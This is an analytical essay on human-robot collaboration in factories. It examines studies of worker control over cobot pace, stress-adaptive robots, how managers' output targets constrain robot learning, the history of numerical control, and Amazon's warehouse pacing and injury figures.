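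Factories have good reasons to standardise assembly, though, and there may be only one correct way to fit a bearing. Rosen, Wischniewski and Bengler (2025), in *Designing tasks in human-robot interaction*, looked for freedom that such work can still allow. For a study published by Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA), they built an assembly line with two lightweight robots and varied people's control over timing, method and decisions. Among 112 participants, the combination of all three improved the experience of the work. Standardised tasks benefited most from freedom over timing, and people generally preferred longer cycles. The pump maker can therefore let workers decide when the next part comes without letting them redesign the pump.

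Job control did not improve how people rated their interaction with the robot, according to *Job control within semi-automated production tasks* (Rosen, 2023), the longer report on this research. A firm that asks workers only what they think of the robot could therefore miss the benefit of job control.

In Turin, control over timing did change what people thought of the robot. Gervasi, Aliev and colleagues (2022), in *User Experience and Physiological Response in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 42 people screw two flanges onto a base with a cobot's help. Each person did this 12 times, once for each combination of three arm speeds, two distances and two kinds of timing. In half the runs, they pressed a button when they were ready for the robot to go on. In the other half, it went on after 25 seconds regardless. With the button, people rated the robot better on all seven questions, including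 helpfulness, safety and trust, and felt calmer and more in control.

A 25-second timer is a weak comparison, however, because it put pressure on some participants and made others wait when they finished early. A few people still preferred the timer because pressing the button was one more thing to do. Gervasi and colleagues suggest that a robot that recognises when someone has finished might be better than either.

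### When people choose the faster robot

People in the Turin study felt safer and more comfortable with the slowest robot arm than with the fastest, but it bored them, and they found it less helpful and less natural to work with. Most liked slow movements at first and wanted more speed once they knew where the arm would go. Preferences can therefore change within an hour as well as over months.

*Exploring the Dynamics between Cobot's Production Rhythm, Locus of Control* (Mondellini, Lavit Nicora and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study, measured how a faster rhythm affects output. Each participant built half of a small gearbox while a cobot fetched the other half, and then the person and the cobot joined the halves. Everyone worked for 15 minutes at each of three rhythms, in random order. For one of these, the adapted rhythm, a researcher watched and pressed a key when the person had nearly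 finished. The analysis covered 31 people.

| Robot's rhythm | When the robot arrived | Gearboxes in 15 minutes | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | after about 55 seconds | 12.9 | 4 |
| Adapted | when the person was nearly ready | 16.2 | 13 |
| Fast | after about 15 seconds | 17.8 | 14 |

Switching from the slow rhythm to the adapted one added 3.3 gearboxes because people no longer had to wait. Four people liked the slow rhythm best because it was calm, but the other 27 preferred a quicker one, so this change would suit most workers as well as the firm. Switching to the fast rhythm added another 1.6 gearboxes, or about 10%, and Mondellini and colleagues conclude that the robot was pushing people to work harder than they would at their own pace. Workers and owners are more likely to disagree about this second change. In this experiment, about two thirds of the extra output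 came from removing waits and the rest from pushing people to work harder.

Yet 14 people preferred the fast rhythm. One described it as a competition, and another said it rushed them a little but was still better than the others. Reported emotions and the feeling of control did not differ between the three rhythms. If a robot asked these 31 people for their preference and followed the largest group, it would choose the fast rhythm, which also had the highest output. The 13 who preferred to work at their own pace would then have to work about 10% faster.

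*Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (2025) compared 40 Dutch students who had different amounts of control over a cobot. They assembled five customised keyboards by hand and then five with the cobot, which could fetch keyboards, scan barcodes, collect keys and check the result. Fifteen students could only pause the cobot. Another 13 could also change its speed and decide which tasks it did, and the last 12 could edit its program as well. Of the 25 who could change the speed, 21 raised it and two lowered it.

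The extra control helped output, up to a point. Students who could only pause the robot finished 21% of their keyboards faster than they had by hand. The figure was 44% for those who could change speed and tasks, and 36% for those who could also edit the program, because editing took time and sometimes went wrong. But the researchers found that students used their freedom mainly to save time, which placed more demands on them. Many with control over speed and tasks had to try to catch up with a robot they had sped up themselves. Only 4 of 11 in that group dealt correctly with most of the faulty keys the robot collected. The pause-only group did about as badly, with 6 of 15, because students assumed the slow robot was always right.

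A production target probably explains some of this. A researcher playing the foreman wanted an error-free keyboard every seven and a half minutes. Half of the students who could edit the program said they left it alone because they felt short of time. A robot that learned from their speed settings would have recorded the foreman's target as the students' own preference. The same problem arises with the pump worker who leans forward to meet a target posted on the wall.

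### Adaptive and adjustable robots

An adaptive robot changes its own behaviour, while an adjustable robot leaves the change to the person. Engineers have mostly built the adaptive kind. According to a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun, publications on adaptive automation outnumber those on adjustable automation by ten to one. Calhoun argued for leaving the decision to people. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), which reports an experiment at Ruhr University Bochum, gives some support to adaptive automation.

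Participants assembled a gearbox once by hand and four times with a robot arm that held the gears, placed parts and inserted screws. For 10 people, the arm always ran at 65% of its maximum speed. Eleven could set the speed to 30%, 65% or 100% with buttons. For the remaining six, the speed depended on the distance between the arm's tool and the person's head and hands, which a camera measured five times a second. The arm ran at full speed beyond 75 centimetres, slowed steadily as the person came closer and stopped at 25 centimetres.

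A gearbox took an average of 320 seconds with the adaptive robot, 381 with the buttons and 446 at constant speed. People who worked with the adaptive robot also reported more flow, the feeling of being absorbed in a task, than people with the constant-speed robot. The buttons gave people a greater sense of autonomy than the constant speed did, but people also found the work more demanding, perhaps because they had to keep judging whether the speed was right. With practice, the button group's demand rating fell from 3.1 to 1.7 by the fourth gearbox, close to the constant-speed group's 1.4.

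The researchers call the speed comparison somewhat "unfair". The constant robot could never exceed 65% speed, while the other two could reach 100%. The times mainly cover the robot's own movements. If the arm had been moving the whole time, raising its speed from 65% to 100% would alone have cut 446 seconds to about 290. The adaptive robot's lead over the constant one may therefore have nothing to do with adaptation. The adaptive group also had only six people, so one or two unusually absorbed participants could have changed the flow result.

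Most people who could set the arm's speed with buttons soon chose full speed, and on average people in this group changed the setting only about once. They felt about as safe as the people with the constant, slower arm. Safety ratings were lowest with the adaptive robot, although the difference was not significant. People may mind a fast arm less when they have chosen the speed.

The Bochum robot also adapted only to distance, and the researchers had picked the distances of 25 and 75 centimetres. It had no information about whether the person was tired or wanted it to hurry. Participants who worked out the rule could control the arm indirectly by leaning back, which may be why they reported about as much autonomy as the people with buttons. At the pump bench, such a rule would slow the arm for a worker who leans in and speed it up for one who keeps away, whatever speed either of them wanted.

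A robot can also decide who does which task. Van Dijk and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Gombolay and colleagues as evidence that people like working with a robot with a fairly high level of automation, even though it takes decisions away from them. But in EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022), 25 workers who learned to use a cobot at their workplace liked to decide for themselves how to divide the tasks, and felt more in control and more competent when they did.

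These findings are compatible if people will give up a decision when they get something in return. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that in the studies where people welcomed the robot's initiative, it brought clear advantages, such as shorter execution times or less rescheduling. Many people would hand over the chore of planning work for a whole team. The pump bench has only four parts and one worker, so there is little to plan, and the worker would get almost nothing back for giving up the choice of order.

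### A game between stress and output

A robot could also adjust the pace to the worker's stress. Messeri, Zanchettin and Rocco (2021), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat this as a two-player game in which player H tries to minimise the person's stress and player R tries to maximise productivity. Each can either adapt to the other's goal or refuse to, which gives four possible outcomes, each with a payoff for both players. The software measures the person's stress and performance during the work and uses the game to estimate the current state of the collaboration.

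It looks for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only its own action. These invented payoffs show how that works, with H's payoff first and R's second:

| | R adapts (eases off) | R refuses (keeps pushing) |
|---|---|---|
| H adapts (speeds up) | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| H refuses (keeps own pace) | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

H gets one point more by refusing, whatever R does, and R gets one point more by refusing, whatever H does. At equilibrium, both therefore refuse and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if neither refused. An equilibrium is where two self-interested players would settle, and it may be neither fair nor good for either of them.

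The Milan system adds a learning procedure to the equilibrium. As Politecnico di Milano's *Cobots* explains, this procedure rewards or penalises the robot according to how its pace affects the person's stress and performance, as judged by the game. In the game, each player compares only its own payoffs, so nobody has to weigh stress against gearboxes. But the reward combines both effects, so somebody has to decide how much each matters. In Milan the researchers made that decision, which is like setting w in the pump bench formula.

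They also wrote the goals of both players. Player H represents the worker's interest in less stress, but the worker can't change that goal to another, such as working faster in the morning to finish early. Player R's goal is the firm's, since the robot itself gains nothing from making gearboxes. The game resembles a negotiation between the worker and the firm, although neither takes part in it.

The researchers compared three ways of setting the pace in a shared assembly task. In one, the robot followed the rhythm the person chose. In another, it varied the pace to raise the person's productivity and ignored stress. The full system varied the pace to account for both productivity and stress. According to Politecnico di Milano, only the full system combined the highest productivity with a significant reduction in stress.

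This result is surprising because one of the losing strategies let people set their own rhythm, and in the tile experiment people were quicker and less burdened when they led. However, the people who led in the tile experiment also chose the order of the work and could ignore the robot. If the Milan result holds up in other tasks, a worker might sometimes be better off with a robot that sets the pace well than with no help in setting it, although the worker would have less say.

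Messeri and colleagues give a reason to reduce stress that an owner could accept without caring about the worker. In their abstract, they call maximum productivity "of paramount importance" and warn that stress can harm people's capabilities, and so the team's performance. In its own account, the laboratory also mentions burnout and workers' well-being. It describes performance as an upside-down U, in which too little stress leaves people bored, too much exhausts them and "the right amount gets the job done".

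When stress is high enough to reduce output, a robot would lower it whether its goal was less stress or only more output. Suppose a worker makes 440 pumps a shift at a stress level of 3 out of 10, 480 at level 5 and 450 at level 7. Lowering stress from 7 to 5 helps the worker and adds 30 pumps. But if the worker is at level 3, a robot that aims only for output would raise stress to 5 to gain the firm 40 pumps. The worker might welcome a livelier shift or might prefer to stay at 3.

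### A robot that reads the heartbeat

*PRO-MIND* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed system from the team behind the mug experiment. Its stated aim is to maximise productivity "without perilously increasing workers' psycho-physical stress". The robot may speed up as long as the worker's stress stays within a safe limit.

Before the work starts, the software calculates a range of possible movements along the arm's path. Quicker movements involve more jerk, meaning that the acceleration changes more abruptly. The software discards any movement if another is quicker without being less smooth, or smoother without being slower. It keeps 15 of the rest, numbered from 1 (the smoothest) to 15 (the quickest), and starts at number 8.

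A chest strap measures the time between heartbeats, and every 30 seconds the software compares the latest average with the previous one. The system treats a shorter interval, which means a faster heartbeat, as a sign of stress and moves towards number 1. A longer interval moves it towards number 15. A camera also looks for frantic movements and for people touching their face or other parts of their body. If the stress score from the camera passes a threshold, the robot slows down by one step without waiting for a change in the heartbeat data.

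The thresholds for speeding up and slowing down differ. Suppose a worker's heart beats every 0.80 seconds at rest, and the average interval then drops to 0.75. With the experiment's settings, the robot moves two steps towards smoother movement, from 8 to 6. If the average returns to 0.80, the robot can move up by as many as five steps, to 11, so the arm can end up faster than it was at the start even though the worker's heart rate is the same.

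While the worker is outside the stressed range, the robot speeds up if the interval lengthens even slightly, but ignores a shortening of up to 0.02 seconds. If the average alternated between 0.80 and 0.81, the arm would climb from number 8 to number 15 in about seven minutes, unless the camera detected stress or the faster arm made the worker's heart race. A separate check slows the arm if the interval has gradually become too short. Still, the system's rules favour speed whenever the evidence of stress is weak. A designer who put the worker's calm first could have swapped the two thresholds.

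The researchers took these values largely from earlier studies. They also measured each participant's heart at rest so that the system adjusts to that person's body, but it has no setting for how much stress the person is willing to accept. Participants answered a questionnaire about whether the system met their needs, but only after the work was over.

Another part of PRO-MIND may be more useful to both sides. It uses a camera to estimate whether the person is paying attention to the arm and how much mental effort they are making. If they are distracted or struggling, the arm takes a different path to keep further away, and it stops only if they come too close. In simulations based on participants' recorded movements, the task took 222 seconds with PRO-MIND, 284 and 237 seconds with two methods that slow the arm near people, and 221 seconds with nobody in the way. The arm could therefore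 give people more room while adding almost no time, so nobody had to weigh comfort against output.

Twenty-four students and research staff then sorted objects for recycling with the full system. For comparison, they also worked with the robot using its quickest movements and then its smoothest, with ten boxes each time. Lagomarsino and colleagues report that PRO-MIND limited workload and stress and made the person and robot more productive together.

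How well such a system protects workers depends on whether the body signals match what people feel, and in Turin they mostly didn't. Participants said they felt much calmer when they controlled the timing, but neither their skin conductance nor their heart rate variability differed significantly. The chest strap in PRO-MIND may be more precise than the Turin wristband, and it measured a different feature of the heartbeat. But lifting a heavy pump housing also raises the heart rate, and a low heart rate doesn't prove that someone is content. A firm in the European Union would also have to check whether the ban on emotion recognition at work covers such a system.

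### From a session to years of shifts

A worker who builds 450 pumps a shift for 220 shifts a year builds 99,000 pumps, while the Bochum participants built four gearboxes with the robot. Each way of working lasted about 15 minutes in both the tile experiment and the rhythm pilot. The Dutch students stayed longest, up to two and a half hours including instructions, questionnaires and a break.

Some of the results don't depend much on how long people work with the robot. If it arrives 40 seconds later than it could, people will wait on the first day and on the thousandth, and a firm that removes the wait will get more gearboxes. The preference for controlling the timing is also fairly well supported. It appears in different tasks and countries, and the participants in the tile experiment were 39 on average and mostly had jobs. The 25 people who liked dividing up the tasks themselves were workers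 at their own workplace. These experiments can't show how much workers will value that control after a year, when pressing the button has become a habit and they may hardly notice having the choice.

The preference for speed is the least reliable finding, because young volunteers who meet a robot for the first time may well enjoy racing it for a quarter of an hour. Two participants who had just finished their sessions saw limits to how long they could do the work. One, in the rhythm pilot, preferred the adapted pace to the fast one but called even the adapted pace sustainable "for a limited time". The other, a Dutch student, compared the keyboard work to a conveyor belt and could imagine doing it for two hours but not for a whole day.

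The volunteers also faced no consequences for going faster, whereas a pump worker who presses the fast button has to consider what the supervisor will expect the next day. That could make real workers more cautious about speed than the students were, though a bonus for output could have the opposite effect. Evidence about pain and injury has to come from workplaces.

*Industry 4.0 and the Job Quality and Well-Being of Manufacturing Workers* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, though it covers digital factory technology in general, not cobots that learn. Greater use of the most common technologies went with more involvement in decisions, but not with more intense work. The study links this involvement to higher job satisfaction and better psychological health. However, the data suggest that the involvement may go with more highly qualified workers, who might not include the person at the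 pump bench. The study also doesn't rule out tighter managerial control and harder work later, as firms get the technology running properly. For example, a cobot set to wait for its worker during the trial period may run on different settings afterwards.

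## How supervisors' and owners' aims reach the robot

Supervisors' and owners' aims can shape the arm's movements even if the software learns only from the worker. Other people decide much of what the arm will do before a worker at the pump bench first takes a part from it. Managers approve the purchase and choose the job. An engineer sets the cycle time and the limits within which the software may make changes. Somebody also picks the people who will give feedback and the test the robot must pass.

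### The case for buying the robot

*Middle managers' agency in shaping socially disruptive technologies* (Curzi, Callari and Lohse, 2026) is based on interviews with 26 middle managers at European manufacturers that had recently introduced cobots or were considering them. To get senior leaders' approval, managers had to show cost savings, higher throughput or better ergonomics, or prove that the robot could work reliably in a complicated production environment.

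Comfort is harder to include in a business case than output. A manager at a chemicals company was installing robots to drill overhead, because decades of that work damage people's shoulders and backs. But the robots would be no faster than people, so the manager found it "very difficult to quantify the benefit". Callari, Curzi and Lohse (2025) point out in *Realising human-robot collaboration in manufacturing* that managers also have no standard criteria for assessing the return on a cobot. Two firms will both count output, but one might also count the injuries it expects to avoid while the other ignores them.

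Suppose people at the pump maker build 450 pumps a shift by hand, and a manager proposes a €66,000 cobot cell to raise output to 480. At a profit of €5 per pump and 220 shifts a year, the extra 30 pumps a shift earn €33,000 a year, so the cell pays for itself in two years. On the gentle setting the bench still makes 450 pumps, so the cell never pays for itself unless the firm also counts savings on sick leave and recruitment. The firm can rule out the gentle setting without anyone objecting to it, because the manager promised 480 pumps and the supervisor now has to deliver them.

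People who buy robots also look for different things in them than people who use them. In *Using vs. Purchasing Industrial Robots*, Hostettler (2024) interviewed six people who helped decide on purchases and eight who worked with robots every day at two Swiss metal-cutting firms. Hostettler showed each person pictures of a human, an industrial robot and a cobot loading a machine, asked which features mattered, and then repeatedly asked why.

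| Topic | Buyers who mentioned it (of 6) | Users who mentioned it (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Running without a person present | 6 | 5 |
| Speed | 4 | 2 |
| Lower costs | 5 | 4 |
| Simple programming | 5 | 7 |
| Less repetitive, hard work | 5 | 8 |
| Being able to plan reliably | 0 | 5 |
| Fear of job loss | 2 | 6 |

Users and buyers both liked robots that run without a person present, but for different reasons. One user was glad to lift less and preferred programming because "you need your brain for it". One buyer said that a robot pays for itself, whereas "a worker continually costs money". Fourteen men at two firms are too few to show how common these views are, and someone who didn't mention speed may still care about it. But two users mentioned quiet, smooth movement, and no buyers did. If buyers alone write the specification, they may not ask the supplier for it.

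### The choice of job

Managers also choose the robot's work, and that choice can leave it with nobody to learn from. For *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (2025), Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues interviewed 16 managers and 20 workers at 15 small and medium-sized Dutch manufacturers that had used a cobot in production for at least half a year. Managers at seven of the firms said they gave the cobot large batches to earn back the cost of installing it. Most of the cobots handled only a few products, because reprogramming took a long time and new fixtures cost money.

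At every firm, the worker set out the parts, started the cobot and then did something else while it ran, for anywhere from five minutes to ten hours. Although the robots could work beside people, the firms mainly had them work alone. A cobot used this way can't learn how a worker likes to receive a part, because it doesn't hand parts to anyone.

Many workers were happy with this. Seventeen of them described how the cobot had changed their jobs, and none reported less freedom over when or how to work. Seven had more say over their schedule and nine over their methods, often because they could choose between using the cobot and doing the job by hand. But the managers introduced the workers to the researchers, so the sample may be missing workers who disliked the cobot.

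The owners' results were more mixed, with products taking less time than before at five firms and more time at another five. At the four firms where the cobot loaded and unloaded machines, workers thought they were faster than the cobot. Some firms made up for a slow cobot by running it in the evening or at night. An owner may therefore accept a slow robot if nobody has to stand next to it.

The firms also differed in the jobs they created with the cobot. Three gave it the repetitive tasks and moved their workers to more complex ones. Another three used it to simplify the job so that they could also hire people with less training. Whether much the same machine made a job more or less skilled depended on whom the firm hoped to recruit.

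*Working with Bounded Collaboration* (Cheon, Schneiders and Skov, 2022) describes how a cobot changed the job of a welder at a Danish company, whom it calls Margot. She used to clamp pieces of a metal ring to a table, weld them and turn the table by hand between welds. Now she clamps the pieces, steps behind a curtain and presses start, then waits a minute or a minute and a half while the cobot welds. A colleague at the company's cutting station called this distance from the welding a huge advantage of the cobots because it keeps people out of the fumes. But the arm has taken over the part of the job that needed a trained welder. Software could learn how Margot likes to load the table, but her preferences about welding no longer affect how the arm welds unless the firm asks for them.

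### How the firm can fix the pace before the robot learns

The managers whom Curzi and colleagues interviewed mostly fitted robots into existing workflows and changed little else. At the pump bench, the stations before and after the arm would then keep their old rhythm. If the next station needs 480 pumps in a shift of seven and a half hours, the bench has 27,000 seconds to make them, or 56.25 seconds for each. An engineer can write this into the software as a limit on the cycle time T:

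T ≤ 56.25

The arm can still learn from the worker, but the limit leaves it little room to act on what it learns. For the worker from the early shift, a point of strain is worth 4 seconds (w = 4). Suppose the arm can run at any setting between the fast one (56 seconds, strain 5) and the gentle one (60 seconds, strain 3), and each extra second lowers the strain score by half a point. That half point is worth 2 seconds to this worker, so every extra second is a good trade. Without the limit, the arm would choose the gentle setting, which is 4 seconds slower than the fast one. With the limit, the worker's preferences slow the arm by only a quarter of a second, to 56.25 seconds and a strain score of about 4.9.

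The worker's answers are real, the estimate of w is correct, and the arm picks the best setting that the limit allows. But it would pick the same setting if w were 400, because the next station almost entirely determines the pace.

The engineer could replace a strict limit with a penalty, subtracted from the reward for each second beyond 56.25. In the pump bench formula, an extra second gains this worker 2 points through lower strain and loses 1 point for time, for a net gain of 1. A penalty of 2 points a second outweighs that, so the arm again stops at 56.25 seconds. For a worker with w = 10, however, the net gain is 4 points a second, and the arm would go to the gentle setting despite the penalty. A strong enough preference can therefore override a penalty but not a limit. A worker who sees only the arm's final speed can't tell whether the engineer used a penalty or a limit.

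Even when the pace is fixed, the robot can still learn workers' preferences about anything that takes no extra time. If the arm can reach two handover points equally fast, the worker can choose between them without affecting the 480 pumps. But the engineer first has to make the handover point adjustable. If the software can change only the speed, and the cycle time already fixes the speed, the worker's feedback changes almost nothing.

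The layout of the cell can also affect pace. At one company in the material Cheon and colleagues collected, the robots drop to a safe speed when a worker opens a door or reaches into the active area, and return to full speed when the worker leaves. Each slowdown reduces output, so a supervisor with a target to meet has a reason to keep workers away from the arm, even if the workers would rather stay close and watch what it does.

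### Who gives feedback and who accepts the result

A firm that wants feedback on a robot has to decide who its users are. In *Requirements for Successful Human Robot Collaboration*, Dreger, Karthaus and colleagues (2024) studied plans for a mobile robot that brings tools and parts to workers who assemble car doors, through one discussion with seven developers and another with eight users. The users were people responsible for the assembly line at a large car maker, and the researchers count line managers as users along with assembly workers. If a firm trained a robot on "user feedback" in this broad sense, a line manager's view of a good handover could become part of the reward for a robot at someone else's workstation.

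The car-door robot brings the same tool whether a worker calls it or the workflow system sends it when the work reaches a certain point. A worker might experience the robot as help when they call it, but as a deadline when the system sends it. Participants worried that it would arrive before the worker was ready.

Firms often ask for volunteers to try a cobot before other workers do. According to Cheon and colleagues, these volunteers were usually enthusiastic about new technology, and managers counted on them to win over their coworkers. One project engineer liked having workers "on my side of the table", and admitted that they didn't contribute the big things, but said involving just one made the whole department feel involved. At another company, managers bought the cobots first, and the production supervisor then looked for ways to get the team excited about them.

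Enthusiasts can help a firm introduce a robot, but their preferences are a poor guide to other workers'. If the pump maker takes the arm's starting settings from two volunteers who enjoy working with it, the settings may suit only them. Cheon and colleagues' evidence has a similar weakness. Their 115 company cases came from two robot makers' marketing material and mostly gave managers' views, and only two of their 14 interviewees were production workers. The study is therefore better evidence of how firms present cobots than of what workers think of them.

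Finally, the firm has to choose how to measure whether the robot is good enough. In the car-door project, the developers suggested that the robot should perform at least 90% of its functions successfully. At the pump bench, where the arm hands over 1,800 parts a shift, that standard would allow 180 failures a shift, or one every two and a half minutes. The users wanted higher reliability than the developers did and saw malfunctions as a source of stress.

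If the pump maker's only test is 480 pumps a shift, an arm that has learned the gentle setting fails because it makes only 450. The engineer then has to speed it up, regardless of what it learned. Suppose the firm adds a second test, a strain score of no more than 4. To pass it, the arm needs at least 58 seconds per pump, which limits output to about 465 pumps a shift. No setting passes both tests, so someone has to lower the output target, accept more strain or pay to redesign the bench. With both tests in place, managers have to confront this conflict before the worker's shoulder starts to hurt.

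### Where supervisors stand

Supervisors and other middle managers carry out many of these decisions, and their loyalties vary. At the Swiss firms, Hostettler counted a workshop foreman among the robots' users and a plant manager among their buyers. Both are responsible for production, but only the foreman is close to the daily work.

Some managers in Curzi and colleagues' study sided with workers against pressure from above. One complained that leaders wanted "more and more and more and quicker and quicker" while the team was still developing the system. Another described senior leadership's challenge to raise productivity and cut labour costs, and said managers had to explain what the robots could and couldn't achieve. Several argued for introducing robots more slowly, with time for training. A repair manager wanted the business to decide whether it cared only about cost and automation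 or also about keeping its workers and developing their skills.

Workers may share the supervisor's wish for a predictable bench. At the Swiss firms, five of the eight users valued being able to plan.

The managers mostly went along with the owners on whether to automate at all. They moved ahead with the robots as senior leaders wanted, and in return tried to secure retraining, safe design and continued employment for workers. Curzi and colleagues call this a negative compromise, in which each side makes concessions to avoid a damaging fight. The concessions they list do not include control over pace. Managers were also careful to tell workers that robots would enhance their jobs and not replace them. Some managers clearly believed this, but they also needed workers to accept the robots.

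Managers also have their own aims. Most of the 26 worked in engineering, automation or technology, where getting a robot to work is part of the job. They used conferences and university partnerships partly to gain credibility inside their firms. One wanted workers to fix faults themselves so that production wouldn't have to wait for engineers. That could make a worker's job more interesting, but it also adds responsibility. Curzi and colleagues warn that firms may not recognise or pay for that extra responsibility. Some workers were already asking whether their pay would fall because the robot shared the job.

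These are managers' descriptions of their own conduct, and people tend to describe themselves as considerate. The study didn't interview their workers or bosses. In one of its stories, workers clearly got their way. A construction company tried out an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that supports the body, but passing colleagues laughed at the volunteer wearing it. The volunteer took it off, and the company never managed to bring exoskeletons back to the shop floor. The manager said the union always defends a worker who doesn't want such a device. Workers could probably stop an unpopular cobot the same way, but refusing a robot is simpler than getting an engineer to raise its cycle time from 56 seconds to 58.

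### Record-playback and numerical control

When engineers began to automate metal-cutting machine tools in the 1940s, they faced a similar choice about who should instruct the machine. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric developed a method called record-playback at Schenectady, New York. The machine recorded the movements while a machinist made a part, and then repeated them. This was much like guiding a cobot's arm by hand today, because the program came from a skilled person doing the work.

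With numerical control, by contrast, programmers described the part's shape mathematically and converted the description into commands for the cutting tool. They could do this in an office, without a machinist. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on the method from 1949 to 1959, and it later became the standard way to automate machine tools.

The historian David Noble argued that numerical control did not win on its merits alone. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) rejected the idea that technology develops along a single path of its own and that society merely feels the effects. He expanded the argument in *Forces of Production* (1984), where he claimed that the Air Force had created the market for numerical control and that companies passed over rival methods that left control of production with skilled workers, for that reason. A machinist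 who records the program also sets its pace, but managers can set the pace themselves if the program comes from an office.

The early costs give this some support. Development alone cost the military $62 million, according to lecture notes on *Social Choice in Machine Design*. The machines performed poorly and were too expensive for small firms, and their designers had assumed that programming would be trivial because they didn't realise how much machinists knew. Companies concerned only with cost would have had good reason to wait. Yet General Electric and Westinghouse adopted numerical control eagerly, attracted partly by leverage over unions but also by the postwar excitement about digital computers, according to *The politics of programming* on the blog Rough Type.

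Noble's book had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. After The New York Review of Books reviewed it, a specialist in numerical control wrote to the editors that the argument didn't work for the machine tool industry or for the tool and die makers that supply it.

There is also a good technical case for numerical control. Record-playback can only be as accurate as the machinist who makes the recording, and someone has to produce the first part by hand. A machine working from a mathematical description can cut curved surfaces that a person could hardly follow, and an engineer can correct one dimension without recording the whole part again. Aircraft makers needed such surfaces, and the Air Force could pay for them. Numerical control can also be defended on economic grounds, because a technology that is too expensive in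 its first decade can become the cheapest one later.

Both explanations can be true. The Air Force may have paid for numerical control because it needed complex parts, and managers elsewhere may have liked it because it weakened the machinists' hold on production. The two motives are hard to separate afterwards. If control over workers had been decisive, companies in conflict with strong unions should have adopted the method sooner than similar companies without such unions. But the largest firms could also best afford the machines, so early adoption by General Electric and Westinghouse fits both explanations. The history makes it plausible that managers consider control over workers when they choose a technology, but it is weaker evidence that this decided the contest.

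Shop-floor workers sometimes still program the machines. Of the 20 Dutch workers whom Wolffgramm and colleagues interviewed, 15 programmed the cobot themselves, and many of those who described how their work had changed said it had become more specialised and involved more problem-solving. In that respect they are closer to the machinist with the recorder than to the one whose program arrives from an office. But their managers still decided which products the cobot should handle and how large the batches had to be to earn back its cost. Likewise, the pump worker could teach the arm all its movements and still have to finish a pump every 56.25 seconds.

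## What happened where machines and software set the pace

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, monitor or evaluate people's work. A firm can practise it without robots, for instance by using software to schedule shifts. Amazon's robotic warehouses combine it with machines that carry goods to people. Workers there have kept pace with robots and production targets for years, while most laboratory volunteers worked beside a cobot for minutes. Amazon also has to report the warehouse workers' injuries to the US government.

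### How Amazon sets a picker's pace

*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, gives the fullest public account of work paced by machines and software. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, a picker stands at a workstation while low robots drive up with tall shelving units, often one right after another. The picker takes an item from the unit, turns and puts it in a bin. Amazon measures how many items each person handles an hour (the rate), how long each item takes, and how long the person is inactive. Pickers told the committee that managers expected up to 450 items an hour. People who seal small packages reported 600, or one every six seconds.

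Some workers can watch their rate on a screen all shift, and managers tell them how it compares with their colleagues'. One packer learned from a message that she ranked 8th out of 63. In jobs with a numerical rate, software sends a disciplinary write-up to the slowest 5% of workers, and further write-ups can end in dismissal. In October 2020, the software sent write-ups only if these workers also averaged less than half their expected rate, but the committee did not know whether that condition still applied.

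Amazon denies having fixed quotas. In its reply to the committee, it says it bases expectations on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, so it asks only for what the vast majority already manage. Such a target has the same weakness as a robot that learns from behaviour. If pickers hurry because they fear a write-up, their hurried pace becomes the evidence for what is achievable. Used on its own, a rule that flags the slowest 5% would also flag 50 people in every 1,000 whether the site averages 250 items an hour or 350.

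The comparison with factory cobots has limits. Amazon's robots carry shelves, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that they learn what a picker finds comfortable. They also deliver faster than most people could comfortably work, whereas workers at some of the Dutch factories that Wolffgramm and colleagues visited thought they worked faster than the cobot. Nearly all of the evidence is about one company, mostly in one country. This evidence can't show how well a robot learns preferences, but it is much better evidence of how a firm behaves when it can set people's pace item by item and its own analysts warn that the pace is injuring them.

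### Fewer severe injuries and more minor ones

Amazon told workers that robots would make their jobs easier, but it also expected them to handle more items. According to an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, summarised in Carrier Management (2020), the company expected workers to grab and scan about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones. Much of the difference is presumably walking time. Without the walking, a picker can handle more items without hurrying, but also repeats the same reach and turn far more often.

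George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran of how automation affects injuries. They used yearly injury records from 2016 to 2020 for 141 Amazon fulfilment centres, the warehouses that store goods and pack orders. They counted an injury as severe if the worker had to miss days of work, as with a broken bone or a bad fall, and non-severe otherwise. Robots were associated with a 40% lower rate of severe injuries and a 77% higher rate of non-severe ones.

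The effect on total injuries depends on the initial mix of severe and minor ones. A warehouse with 5 severe and 5 minor injuries a year per 100 workers would go to 3 severe and about 9 minor, so the total would rise from 10 to 12. The total would fall only if minor injuries had been less than about half as common as severe ones. Amazon chose which warehouses to automate, so other differences between the sites may explain some of the change.

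The pattern makes sense if robots take over dangerous jobs and leave people with fewer, faster and more repetitive ones. It also matters to anyone who writes a reward function, because software that counted only lost working days would score the robots as a large improvement and omit pickers who keep working with sore wrists.

Simpler comparisons of Amazon's robotic and non-robotic warehouses contradict each other. A union coalition's figures, reported by OnLabor, put the 2019 serious injury rate at robotic sites at 7.9 per 100 workers, more than 54% above the rate at other sites. Amazon says that in 2022 both recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) and lost-time injuries were less frequent at its robotic sites. The company may have made those sites safer in between, but the two sides also use different injury measures. In addition, Amazon uses robots in warehouses for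 smaller items, while other sites handle larger goods, so one would expect fewer heavy-lifting injuries at robotic sites even if the robots had no effect.

Amazon reports that its global rate of recordable injuries has fallen 43% in six years and its lost-time injury rate 70%. However, *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the same union coalition, the Strategic Organizing Center, analysed the injury data Amazon gives the government and found that its serious injury rate in 2024 was nearly twice that of other warehouses. The coalition's *'Get back to work'* calculated that Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers but had 56% of the industry's serious injuries, which also implies a rate about double everyone else's.

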